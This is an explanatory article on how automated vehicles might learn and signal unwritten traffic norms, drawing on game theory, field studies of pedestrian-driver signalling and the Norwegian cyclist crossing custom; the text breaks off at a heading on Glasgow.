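# How automated vehicles infer and signal unwritten traffic norms

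## What an unwritten traffic norm is

An unwritten traffic norm is an expectation that road users share, that no law or sign states, and whose breach draws disapproval. For example, a driver slows to let someone cross, or a cyclist waits for a van to clear a narrow gap, though no law requires it. People who walk, cycle and drive often rely on such norms when they want the same stretch of road at the same time and signals, signs and traffic law don't settle who goes first. The norms differ from place to place, and newcomers mostly have to work them out for themselves. Automated vehicles now share the street with these people. Their software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a particular part of a city. Companies such as Waymo run them as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver.

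Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb of a street with no signal, sign or painted crossing. A car is about four seconds away, and the local law gives neither of them priority. The pedestrian wants to cross now, and the driver wants to avoid stopping. Either can safely go first if the other waits, but they have only those four seconds to agree on who goes, without speaking. Researchers call a meeting like this an interaction. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts a definition that requires at least two road users who seem to be adjusting to the possibility that both will want the same space at the same time. Two drivers facing different lights at a signalled junction usually do not interact in this sense, because the lights already determine who goes first.

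In Britain, drivers have a legal duty to stop at a full zebra crossing, which has white stripes and a yellow globe on a post at each end. A "simple zebra" has only the stripes and creates no such duty. *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) cites earlier findings that drivers and pedestrians treat the simple kind as a real zebra anyway. In one of the paper's own experiments, 289 UK drivers looked at photographs of junctions for 1.5 seconds each, from the viewpoint of someone about to turn into a side road. Although the stripes had no legal force, drivers rated themselves more likely to give way when the photograph included them, and rated the pedestrian's right of way as stronger. The drivers were reporting on themselves, so they may have overstated their willingness to give way.

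### Law, norm and regularity

A law is an explicit rule set by the state, with formal penalties for breaking it. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) contrasts laws with social norms, which are often unspoken, have no clear date of origin and are enforced through informal rewards and punishments such as praise or ridicule. A regularity is something most road users do, whether or not anyone expects it of them.

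A social norm differs from a mere regularity, although both can look like many people doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) illustrates the difference with brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because other people do. On Bicchieri's account, someone who follows a social norm believes that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people think one ought to follow it and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). The person's willingness to conform depends on these beliefs and can disappear if the beliefs do.

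The "Pittsburgh left" is a driving norm in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, that conflicts with the law. Two cars face each other at a red light, each first in line, with one signalling left and the other waiting to go straight. When the light turns green, the left-turning car goes first, crossing the other's path. TribLIVE's *'Pittsburgh Left' seen by many as a local right* compares this with the Pennsylvania Driver's Manual, which requires drivers turning left to yield to oncoming traffic. *6 laws every Pennsylvania newbie needs to know* (2025), on the University of Pittsburgh's news site, Pittwire, includes the turn but says that it is "not really a law" and that many locals regard it as a courtesy.

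The Pittsburgh Left is a norm because people get angry when someone gets it wrong. Spotlight PA's *The right and wrong of the Pittsburgh Left* (2022) quotes an anonymous Reddit post by a newcomer who kept trying to wave off the offer to turn first, and found that the drivers making the offer got angry. One post is thin evidence, but a driver going straight has complained too. Pittsburgh Magazine's *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?* recalls that Le'Veon Bell, then a running back for the Pittsburgh Steelers, raged in 2016 at a driver who had taken the turn uninvited: "I never gave you the blinkers!" At least as Bell understood the custom, the driver going straight may offer the turn, usually with a wave or a flash of the headlights, and the driver turning left should wait for the offer.

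Some people in the city don't accept even that much. Critics point out that the hurried turn doesn't account for pedestrians, and Spotlight PA reports that the city now designs some intersections to discourage it.

The same magazine article mentions that Pittsburgh drivers slow down in tunnels, a habit that puzzles the writer. It may be as common as the left turn, but it is only a regularity, since nothing suggests that anyone would resent a driver who kept a steady speed.

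Drivers can also fail to follow a written rule regularly. Since 2022, the UK's Highway Code has told drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road the driver is turning into. Poulter and colleagues cite an observational study in London in which 31% of drivers turning from a main road into a side road gave way to pedestrians in this situation.

### The crossing game

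Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why road users need norms. In the crossing game, the pedestrian and the driver choose at the same moment whether to go or wait. If one goes while the other waits, the one who goes gets 1 and the one who waits gets 0. If both wait, each loses 1 to delay and confusion, and if both go, each loses 100. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the driver's.

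| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

The figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on their order. The driver does better to wait if the pedestrian goes (0 beats −100) and to go if the pedestrian waits (1 beats −1). The same holds with the roles reversed. That leaves two stable outcomes, in each of which one goes and the other waits. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by switching alone.

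Many researchers describe meetings like this as games of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interact or counteract?* that most traffic fits a different game, called Leader. In Chicken, a player would rather see both sides back down than back down alone, whereas in Leader, yielding to someone who then goes is the second-best result, and a stalemate in which both yield is worse. The payoffs above make the crossing game a Leader game, which seems right for a street, where almost everyone would rather let a car pass than stand there while nobody moves.

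The table doesn't show which of the two stable outcomes to expect. The economist Robert Sugden, quoted in Collins's *Spontaneous order* (2013), argued that reasoning alone cannot solve games of this type. Two perfectly rational players have too little information to choose if they know nothing about how other people have played. Ordinary people can choose because shared experience makes one outcome stand out.

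*Normative expectations* (Sugden, 2012) describes a bridge on the author's route to work that is too narrow for two vehicles to pass and has no priority signs. When two vehicles approach from opposite ends with clear road between them, the one nearer the bridge keeps its speed and the other gives way. Sugden calls this the first-on rule, and guessed it on first coming to the bridge, by analogy with "first come, first served". The rule largely enforces itself, because if two drivers meet in the middle, both are worse off, whichever one has to reverse. Each driver therefore does best to keep going only if they expect the other to give way.

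Philosophers call this kind of self-enforcing rule a convention. People can keep following a convention even if nobody disapproves of those who break it, though disapproval tends to develop. Bicchieri notes that people easily come to believe that what usually happens ought to happen, and to feel that others owe them the usual behaviour.

Law can also pick out a stable outcome, but it works best when people expect each other to follow it. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers who ignore the seat-belt law, and even those who drive drunk, usually still keep to the left. In Pittsburgh, law and custom pick out different stable outcomes, which causes trouble when one driver follows the law and the other follows the custom. If a law-abiding newcomer wants to turn left and a local yields, both wait. If the newcomer is going straight and a local turns left, expecting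 the newcomer to yield, both go.

Now take the norm away. Suppose each player goes with some probability, chosen so that the other gains nothing by preferring one action to the other. Let *p* be the probability that the other player goes. The expected payoff from going is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100) = 1 − 101*p*

and the expected payoff from waiting is

(1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × 0 = *p* − 1.

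The two are equal when 102*p* = 2, so in the game's mixed equilibrium each player goes with probability 2/102, or just under 2%. Both players wait with probability (100/102)², which is about 96%. Exactly one goes about 4% of the time, and both go about once in 2,600 encounters.

Each player's expected payoff is about −0.98, barely better than a guaranteed standoff. Under any norm that both players know, the one who has to wait gets 0, so even that player is better off with the norm than without it.

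Raising the penalty for a collision makes the standoff more common. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 100, each player goes only 0.2% of the time, and both wait in 99.6% of encounters. Other payoffs can make the mixed equilibrium dangerous instead of slow. In one setting of the vehicle-pedestrian game in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), the vehicle keeps its speed a quarter of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time, so in one encounter out of eight the pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has not slowed.

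Real people rarely stand frozen as much as 96% of the time, which is some evidence that they are not playing this equilibrium. They do get stuck occasionally. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) calls this "deadlock" and gives a filmed example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk and a car turning right. Another important limitation of the game is that both sides choose once and simultaneously, which people on a street do not do. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reviews a closer model, "sequential chicken", developed by Fox and colleagues. The two sides choose between slowing and continuing as they converge, so each can respond to what the other has just done.

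### Implicit and explicit signals

When road users can see each other, every change of speed gives them information. An implicit signal is a movement that both controls the vehicle and shows others what it will do. Early braking, the standard example, slows the car and also shows a pedestrian that the driver means to yield. An explicit signal is an act whose only purpose is to communicate, such as a wave, a horn or a flash of the headlights. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, note that the way people communicate can differ between regions and cultures, although explicit gestures were rare at the junctions they observed in three European cities.

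Implicit signals can also be enough to decide who goes first. De Ceunynck and colleagues describe entering an intersection at high speed as a strategic move. The other road user can't be sure the fast car will stop, or even that it can, so they stop instead. On Sugden's bridge, the nearer car makes a milder version of the same move by holding its speed.

A driver who waves another car through does not commit anyone else to yield. The owner of a driving school told Pittsburgh Magazine that the Pittsburgh left is riskiest where there are two lanes of oncoming traffic and only one driver is waving.

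### How a driving system handles other people

An automated vehicle's software perceives, predicts and plans many times a second. It first uses sensor data to work out what is nearby, where each thing is and how fast it is moving. Waymo's cars, according to TribLIVE, use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software then predicts what might happen next. For example, it might give a pedestrian at the kerb a 70% chance of staying put and a 30% chance of stepping out. Finally, it chooses a path and a speed that make progress while keeping a safe distance from everything that might get in the way. Some developers write separate programs for these jobs, and others train a single neural network to do most of this work. The European research project that Merat and colleagues describe added a safety layer to take over when an interaction fails because one side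 has misread the other.

Norms matter to both prediction and planning. The software has to predict what a pedestrian will do, and its plan has to account for what the pedestrian expects of the car. The two tasks are linked, because whether the pedestrian steps out depends partly on whether the car slows.

Engineers can build a norm into an automated vehicle by writing it as a rule, such as slowing to walking pace whenever someone stands within a metre of the kerb, facing the road. Anyone can read such a rule, test it and change it, but a city would need a great many of them. De Ceunynck and colleagues, who studied automated shuttles in Oslo, think it is impossible to foresee every situation a shuttle will meet and set the best decision in advance.

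Imitation learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Developers record human driving and train a model to predict, from each recorded situation, what the human did next. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and the human's actions. With enough examples, the model can handle situations that engineers didn't think to describe, including those governed by local customs they hadn't heard of.

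But the model learns a regularity. Of the London drivers, 31% gave way when turning. A model trained on them will yield about three times in ten if it copies the human mix of actions, and never if it always picks the most common action. Either way, it has learned accurately from its data but still breaks the Highway Code. In Pittsburgh, it would learn both the slowdown in tunnels and the left turn, but not which one people care about. And if the recordings include only the positions and speeds of vehicles, without the wave or the flash of headlights, an invited left turn looks much like an uninvited one, so the model could end up driving like the man who infuriated Le'Veon Bell.

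The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse common behavior with a norm. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) draws on a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving, and uses "normative" for summary statistics of how they drove. These statistics are useful for designing vehicles, but they describe what drivers do, not what they expect of one another. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025) gets somewhat closer to expectations by counting how often a driver takes the right of way from someone else, on the grounds that this provokes other drivers. Even that count requires deciding beforehand who had the right of way, and in Pittsburgh the rule in the Driver's Manual can differ from what the oncoming driver expects.

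Waymo will have to deal with both. In September 2026 its cars were driving themselves around Pittsburgh with a safety driver behind the wheel, and WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reported that the company was still waiting for state permission to remove the driver.

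## How pedestrians and drivers settle who goes first

A Pittsburgh driver who offers someone the left turn usually waves or flashes the headlights. On ordinary streets elsewhere, people seem to use such signals far less. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports very few of them in 701 interactions between a pedestrian and a vehicle, observed at six crossing points in Leeds, Munich and Athens in late 2017. Most people settled who went first by how they moved, with one side slowing and the other going ahead.

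### What observers counted

The researchers worked in teams of three. Two picked the next pedestrian who looked likely to cross in front of an approaching vehicle. One then watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver, from when the pedestrian was a few metres from the road until they reached the other side. Both described what they saw into a voice recorder, then together filled in a checklist of 99 types of event, such as a raised hand or a wave, which the researchers later merged into 20. They made 989 observations and dropped 288 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle didn't end up interacting.

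No driver honked, and only two flashed their lights. Observers could report on the driver's hands in 475 interactions, and the driver gestured in 19 of these (4%). About 6% of pedestrians gestured, averaged across the sites. Far more pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle.

Vehicle and pedestrian movement varied greatly from site to site. The table gives the share of vehicles that slowed or stopped for the pedestrian the team was watching, and the share of pedestrians who slowed or stopped. A vehicle that slowed and then stopped can count in both columns.

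| Site | Interactions | Vehicle slowed | Vehicle stopped | Pedestrian slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, intersection | 200 | 30% | 7% | 85% |
| Athens, intersection | 211 | 17% | 9% | 56% |
| Munich, intersection | 107 | 21% | 21% | 78% |
| Munich, traffic island | 87 | 11% | 10% | 99% |
| Munich, jaywalking spot | 25 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Munich, zebra crossing | 71 | 73% | 55% | 66% |

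Pedestrians had priority only at the zebra crossing. Most drivers slowed for them there, while none did at the jaywalking spot in the same city. The share of vehicles that slowed varied much less across the three intersections, from 17% to 30%, although each was in a different country. In this sample, the type of crossing was a better guide to whether a driver would yield than the country was, but the jaywalking spot had only 25 interactions.

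These figures also suggest why so few people signalled. In the crossing game, a signal is most useful when the players don't know which of the two stable outcomes to expect. At the jaywalking spot, nearly every pedestrian slowed or stopped and no driver slowed for them, so both sides seem to have known already who would wait and had little to communicate.

The drivers most relevant to unwritten norms are those who slowed although they had priority. There were 128 of them in 630 interactions across the five sites without a zebra crossing, or about 20%. Some may have yielded as a courtesy, and others may have braked because the pedestrian had already stepped out. The published percentages can't separate the two because they combine everything from the approach to the far kerb, without the order of events. They also can't show whether anyone would have resented a driver who kept going, which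 is necessary for the courtesy to be a norm rather than only a regularity.

Slowing can be ambiguous for the pedestrian too. In Leeds, 59 vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 116 for other traffic, while 13 stopped for the pedestrian and 53 for traffic. A pedestrian who took every slowing car as an offer to let them cross would often have been wrong. The observers noted a reason each time, but someone at the kerb has to guess the reason quickly enough to act on it.

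Lee and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could yield as some drivers did, by slowing without coming to a complete stop, which would keep traffic flowing. The counts support this only weakly, because they show that drivers yield this way but not how pedestrians respond. Earlier research conflicts on whether pedestrians wait for a full stop before they cross.

### What pedestrians reported

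At the three intersections, the third member of the team approached pedestrians who had just crossed and read them a questionnaire. Sixty-seven people answered in Leeds, 63 in Athens and 14 in Munich. Two questions asked what had helped them decide it was safe to cross. One listed seven things about the vehicle, including its speed, distance and braking, and the other listed five things about the driver, including eye contact, a nod and a hand gesture. For each list, the researchers scored people by the share of items they chose, so someone who chose only speed and distance scored 2/7, or about 29%, for the vehicle.

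Pedestrians in Leeds and Athens scored significantly higher for using information from the vehicle than from the driver, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. If anything, the scoring favours the driver, since each item on the driver list counts for 20% and each item on the vehicle list for only 14%. In Munich there was no significant difference, and only about 20% said they had used nothing from the driver. Lee and colleagues describe the preference for information from the vehicle as consistent across locations, but Munich had only 14 answers, too few to conclude much either way.

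The questionnaire also asked pedestrians how they had shown that they wanted to cross. Stepping forward was the only signal that a majority reported in any city, and only in Munich (70%). Across the cities, 27% said they had used eye contact.

When asked what else had helped, only one pedestrian in Leeds mentioned "knowledge of normal behaviour at this crossing", which is very close to what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. Others may rely on the same knowledge without noticing that they do, so they would not report it in a questionnaire.

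Pedestrians in Athens were more likely than those elsewhere to report using eye contact to show they wanted to cross, and also more likely to report using no information from the vehicle or driver. Observers found that 84% of pedestrians in Athens kept their pace while crossing, compared with 41% in Leeds.

The people at the two sites were different, so the observations don't establish that Athens has a norm of walking out with confidence. The Leeds intersection is beside a university, and the observers judged 83% of the pedestrians there to be between 18 and 30. In Athens most looked between 30 and 60, and 65% were men walking alone, compared with 30% in Leeds. Lee and colleagues warn that road design, traffic density and weather may also have contributed to the difference. Researchers would have to compare similar people at similar junctions to show that an automated vehicle should behave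 differently in Athens.

The choice of sites and hours probably affected how many signals the observers saw. All six sites had a 50 km/h speed limit, except on one arm of the Munich intersection. The teams avoided rush hour because they found it too hard to follow two individuals then. Lee and colleagues expect explicit signals to be more common on slower roads, at close range and in deadlocks. So a gesture that appears in only 4% of interactions could still be important if people would otherwise get stuck in those interactions.

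We also can't infer much about the rest of the world from three European cities. *A bip, a beeeep and a beep beep*, by Laurier, Muñoz and colleagues, describes how drivers in Chennai, India, use their horns as "impressively varied". An engineer who had seen only the European counts might leave the horn out of a traffic model, which would then miss much of what drivers in Chennai communicate.

### Offers made with movement

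Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, studies the same problem by closely examining short video clips. In *Designing motion* (2023), Brown, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen used video of traffic from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to identify five basic elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown writes that people combine these elements to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences.

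When a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and a car is four seconds away, the gap, speed, position, turn signals and stopping can all help settle who goes first. The gap is the space in front of the car, which the driver can widen by slowing early. A driver who holds a steady speed or accelerates appears to be claiming the right to go first. Position applies to both the pedestrian and the car. A pedestrian with their toes over the kerb seems to want to cross, while one standing a step back and turned towards a friend does not. A turn signal can show that the car will turn off before it reaches the pedestrian. It is an explicit signal, while the other four are implicit. Stopping is the most emphatic way to yield, although the Leeds counts show that cars stop much more often for other reasons.

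Combining elements can remove some of this ambiguity. A driver who slows for a queue usually stays fairly close to the car in front, while one who slows to let someone cross leaves a space there. The gap helps the pedestrian tell the difference even if the drop in speed is identical. *Interaction between road users* (Haddington and Rauniomaa, 2014) examines recordings of drivers offering space to others.

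An offer made this way also gives each side time to reconsider. The driver eases off, the pedestrian steps forward, and the driver brakes harder. If the pedestrian stays put instead, the driver can speed up again, having lost a second or two. This is much closer to "sequential chicken" than to a game where each side chooses only once.

*Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues, 2022) analysed video from a small electric vehicle that a person drove around a university campus in Sydney. Part of the route ran through shared spaces, where planners have removed kerbs, markings and signals so that people and vehicles use the same ground. In one sequence, six people were playing with a ball in front of the vehicle. One of them noticed it and crossed his hands in front of his chest to tell the others to stop. He guided everyone aside to clear a path, then gestured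 for the driver to come through, and the driver accepted the offer by driving on.

The players stopped, then changed position, and the man invited the driver into the gap only after it had opened. This order matters because the driver would have had good reason to hesitate if the man had gestured while the ball was still in play. Without any gesture, the driver might have wondered whether the players had left the space for the vehicle or had drifted apart as part of the game.

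On another drive, the driver waited two and a half minutes while a wheelchair user and two helpers, unaware of the vehicle, blocked a narrow entrance. An elderly woman passing by spoke to the three people and guided them out of the way, then smiled and nodded at the driver. A driver who stops and waits is in effect asking to come through, but only someone who notices the vehicle can respond. Brown's elements work only if someone notices them, and a horn or a voice is useful partly because it can reach people who are looking elsewhere.

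Wang and colleagues also recorded 304 interactions in about 5.6 hours of driving through shared spaces. Pedestrians changed their path in 108 of them, moved out of the way from a standing position in 40, stopped to give way in 22, and gestured to give way in only two. This fits the European finding that people mostly communicate by moving, even though one might expect more gestures at the very low speeds in these spaces.

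But the way the vehicle was driven probably influenced these numbers. The driver did not stop unless pedestrians were blocking the way, so pedestrians usually had to adjust. The driver also used the horn and communicated directly as little as possible, and people who get no signals may send fewer back. The vehicle looked like a golf cart covered in sensors, which may be why pedestrians gazed at it with curiosity in 128 of the interactions. Since the researchers coded an interaction only when a pedestrian reacted, their figures don't show how many people took no notice.

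A checklist would record the ball game and the blocked entrance in much the same way, because in both a vehicle waited, some pedestrians moved and somebody nodded or gestured. Film allows a researcher to replay the scene and find out what each person was responding to. Unlike the European percentages, sufficiently detailed film can show whether a driver braked before a pedestrian stepped out, as an offer, or afterwards, to avoid a collision.

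Close analysis of film can't show how common a sequence is, however, because researchers choose the sequences that interest them. The ball game couldn't show that pedestrians directed traffic in only two of 304 interactions, and no collection of clips could show that no driver honked in 701 interactions, because that requires a record of all the times when nothing happened. Counting also lets researchers make comparisons, such as between the zebra crossing and the jaywalking spot. A developer needs film analysis to work out what a movement means and counts to decide how often to expect it.

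The two groups disagree about how much detail is useful to a machine. Lee and colleagues concentrated on behaviour that an automated vehicle could easily copy, and they suggest that the finer movements sociologists describe may not be useful for that purpose. Brown, quoted in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), thinks that a self-driving system must "understand the social interactions on the road". Brown's view has some support from films of automated vehicles halting at small misunderstandings that people would settle with a glance or a gesture.

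### Whether eye contact matters

Official advice treats eye contact as important, but researchers are more divided. Lee and colleagues quote the advice in California's driver handbook that pedestrians make eye contact with approaching drivers "to make sure you are seen", and find similar advice from Arizona and Alberta. The European teams planned to record eye contact but removed it from their checklist because, after a week of practice, observers could not establish it with certainty. Their observations therefore can't show that eye contact is rare. Their only evidence on that point is the questionnaire, in which a minority of pedestrians said they had used it.

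Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier (2015) used a field experiment to test whether a pedestrian's stare affects drivers' stopping at a crossing. Lee and colleagues list it among the studies suggesting that eye contact plays a role. It is hard to isolate the effect of a stare just by watching pedestrians, because those who stare at drivers may also stand closer to the road or set off sooner, and either could make a driver stop. In an experiment, researchers decide who stares and when, so they can keep those other things the same.

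The findings of the experiment and the questionnaire can both be right because they concern different people's decisions. The experiment tested whether a pedestrian's look changes what the driver does. In the questionnaire, pedestrians reported what they had used to decide when to cross, and they mostly named the movement of the car. A pedestrian could get a driver to slow down by looking at them, then watch the car to see whether it slows, without checking whether the driver looked back.

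These two findings have different consequences for automated vehicles. If a pedestrian's look affects drivers, it is probably because they learn something from it about what the pedestrian wants, and software could use the same information in its predictions. If pedestrians needed a look in return, a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat would need a substitute for it. There is better evidence that a pedestrian's look affects drivers than that pedestrians need a look in return.

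Speed may explain some of the disagreement between studies. At 50 km/h, a car four seconds away is about 56 metres away, and it is hard to see where a driver is looking from that distance. At the Sydney vehicle's speed of 7.6 km/h, it would be about 8 metres away. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found pedestrians made more eye contact with drivers on slower roads.

A car park is a good place to study how road users settle who goes first, because vehicles move slowly and often no rule gives anyone priority. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) observed one at Leeds railway station over four days in December 2017, where vehicles generally stayed below 25 km/h. They recorded 66 interactions between a pedestrian and a driver and 124 between two drivers. Each observer followed one of the two road users and logged their actions in order,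 which the European percentages don't show. The observers stood nearby because a rooftop camera could miss gestures and head movements.

Interactions were most uncertain when the pedestrian did not look towards the driver. Drivers responded by slowing down without stopping completely. When two drivers met, looking towards the other driver also influenced who took priority, as did signals from the vehicle, which were associated with going first.

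These results are only suggestive because they come from so few interactions in a single car park. Observation also can't rule out that pedestrians who fail to look differ in some other way, such as walking faster or changing direction. Still, the results fit the field experiment better than they fit the idea that only the vehicle's movement matters.

Group size also seems to matter, but its effect varies by place. In the car park, drivers were more likely to give priority to a group than to a pedestrian alone. In Sydney, Wang and colleagues found that groups were more likely than people on their own to move out of the vehicle's way, with 27 cases compared with about 15 expected by chance. The difference may come from the driving, since the Sydney vehicle kept going unless someone blocked it. It may also arise because groups more often stand talking in the middle of the path. Either way,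 a system that learned about groups in one of these places could easily predict wrongly in the other.

A pedestrian who sees a car can still misjudge the situation. Uttley and colleagues cite Habibovic and Davidsson's (2012) analysis of collisions involving vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians. In 70% of these collisions, the person had seen the vehicle but misunderstood the situation or planned the wrong action.

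## How cyclists and drivers depart from the written rule

Most of the turning drivers in the London study kept going when they should have given way under the Highway Code. At Norwegian zebra crossings, however, drivers often stop for cyclists who are legally required to wait.

Norway allows cycling on pavements, and where a pavement or shared path meets a road, the crossing usually has zebra stripes. Drivers must give way there to anyone on foot, but cyclists who ride across must give way to cars. If a cyclist gets off and wheels the bicycle across, drivers must give way, according to guidance from the Norwegian Railway Directorate (Jernbanedirektoratet, 2025).

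Torkel Bjørnskau of the Institute of Transport Economics (TØI) in Oslo studied three of these crossings for *The Zebra Crossing Game* (2017). Cyclists approached two of them from a pavement and one from a shared path. According to *Why did the Cyclist Cross the Road?*, a student's summary of the paper on a University of Toronto course blog, drivers at all three crossings let riding cyclists go first in most encounters. Bjørnskau's 2014 conference paper, also called *The Zebra Crossing Game*, had reported the same pattern at two crossings in Oslo.

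### Why drivers might give up their priority

Bjørnskau explains the pattern with a version of the crossing game in which the cyclist has a third option, to get off and walk. The table, based on the student's summary, ranks the six outcomes from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), with the cyclist's rank first and the driver's second.

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist gives way** | 4, 6 | 3, 3 |
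| **Cyclist rides across** | 1, 2 | 6, 5 |
| **Cyclist walks across** | 2, 1 | 5, 4 |

Under the law, either the cyclist gives way and the driver goes, or the cyclist gets off and walks and the driver yields. The second outcome isn't stable, because a cyclist who knows that the driver will yield does better by riding (a payoff of 6 instead of 5). The driver also prefers the cyclist to ride, since a rider clears the road sooner than a walker (5 instead of 4).

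It is a Nash equilibrium for the cyclist to give way and the driver to go, but the outcome changes if the cyclist moves first. Once the cyclist rides out, the driver must choose between yielding, with a payoff of 5, and colliding, with a payoff of 2. The driver yields, and the cyclist gets 6 instead of 4. Bjørnskau therefore predicted that cyclists would ride and drivers would yield, contrary to the rule. The student's summary dates the prediction to 2001, years before the paper appeared, which makes its match with behaviour more impressive than that of an explanation fitted afterwards.

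In this ranking, the outcome also depends heavily on who commits first. If the driver can commit to going, the cyclist's best reply is to give way, and the driver gets 6. A cyclist who moves first gets their best outcome even if we delete the bottom row of the table, so the result doesn't strictly require the option to walk. That option probably helps by weakening the driver's position, because drivers can't credibly insist on going first if the law makes them stop for anyone who steps off a bicycle.

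### Testing the explanation

Phillips, Bjørnskau and Hagman (2007), in *Samspill i Sørkedalsveien*, analysed rush-hour video of a cycle path that crosses a side road in Oslo. Cyclists had no practical way to use the zebra crossing there because its stripes are set back from the path, and the researchers saw no cyclist dismount to cross on foot in any of the three years they studied. Their percentages for who gave way cover only encounters in which someone had to brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

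| | 1997 | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of video | 3 | 26 | 28 |
| Bicycles passing | 359 | 2,920 | 3,165 |
| Only the driver gave way | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Only the cyclist gave way | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Both gave way | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Passes with sudden braking or swerving | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Drivers gave way about three times as often as cyclists, even though cyclists leaving a cycle path normally have to give way and none of them were getting off to walk. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits to this junction from other crossings. A simpler explanation is that drivers coming out of this side road face a give-way sign, which they could take to cover the cycle path as well.

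The path was only weeks old in 1997, yet drivers already gave way most of the time, so the custom doesn't seem to have developed gradually there. Over the next ten years, sudden braking and swerving became much rarer, but the share of encounters in which drivers gave way hardly changed. People seem to have learned to look out for each other without changing their minds about who should go first. But the 1997 figures come from only 54 encounters.

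Drivers may also yield because they think they have to. TØI interviewed about 600 road users, and a high proportion didn't know that cyclists should yield when crossing an ordinary road from a cycle path. Knowing a rule does seem to influence drivers elsewhere. Poulter and colleagues found that UK drivers who knew about the 2022 change to the Highway Code said they were more likely to give way to pedestrians.

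Norway's road authority ran a campaign in 1998 to teach road users, especially cyclists, the traffic rules, but the share of drivers giving way at the Oslo junction barely changed between 1997 and 2001. This slightly favours Bjørnskau's game over ignorance as the explanation for the Norwegian custom. Teaching people the rule should weaken a custom based on ignorance, but under the game, drivers who know the rule should still yield. However, nobody checked whether those drivers had noticed the campaign, and the ambiguous sign remained in place.

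A 2023 study of pedestrians, *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, also gives reason to doubt that equilibrium models describe road users well in general.

None of these counts reveals whether Norwegian cyclists resent a driver who keeps going, so it's unclear whether yielding to them is a norm.

### What could end the custom, and who would pay

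The custom would be very fragile if cyclists rode out without looking. With the invented payoffs of the original crossing game, which include a penalty of 100 for a collision, riding out blindly is worthwhile only if more than 98% of drivers yield. Drivers at the Oslo junction yielded far less reliably than that, so cyclists there must have been watching the cars and holding back when one didn't slow. This lets the custom survive even when a fair number of drivers ignore it.

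The unwritten norm that drivers give way to cyclists is probably weaker where cyclists can't see a car's response in time, or where the car is going too fast to stop. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* (2007), from Lund University in Sweden, found that drivers were most likely to give way to cyclists at crossings beside roundabouts and least likely on stretches between junctions, and calls speed "the key issue". Traffic volume may matter too. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, note that when one road at a junction is busier than another, road users can yield in ways that conflict with the formal rules.

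One of Bjørnskau's own crossings is harder to explain. Drivers there yielded in most encounters, but much less often than at the other two. The student's summary attributes this to crowds of pedestrians, who slowed cyclists so much that they lost little by getting off. But if cyclists lose little by getting off, their threat to do so should be more believable, and drivers should yield more. Perhaps slow cyclists gave drivers more time to go first.

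Fines could end the custom more predictably. If the fine for riding across in front of cars were large enough, cyclists would prefer to walk. That outcome would be stable, since cyclists would have no reason to get back on and drivers would still have to yield. Everyone would be obeying the law, but cyclists and drivers would both take longer to get across.

When one person follows the law and the other follows custom, the consequences depend heavily on which of them is driving. If a driver keeps going, as the law allows, and a cyclist rides out expecting the car to slow, they may collide. The cyclist is much more likely to be hurt and has also broken the rule. According to the student's summary, cyclists consider being hit while riding worse than being hit while walking because they would probably receive less compensation after breaking the rule.

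If the cyclist obeys the law and the driver follows the custom, both wait, usually for only a few seconds. Both gave way in 15–19% of the encounters at the Oslo junction. In 2007 the cyclist then went first in 69 of 72 cases, as the custom would suggest. The road authority, Statens vegvesen, advises cyclists in *Giving way when you cycle* to slow down or stop if they aren't sure who should yield. That is sensible for a cyclist, though it will produce some of these cases where both wait.

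### What cyclists and drivers did in Glasgow

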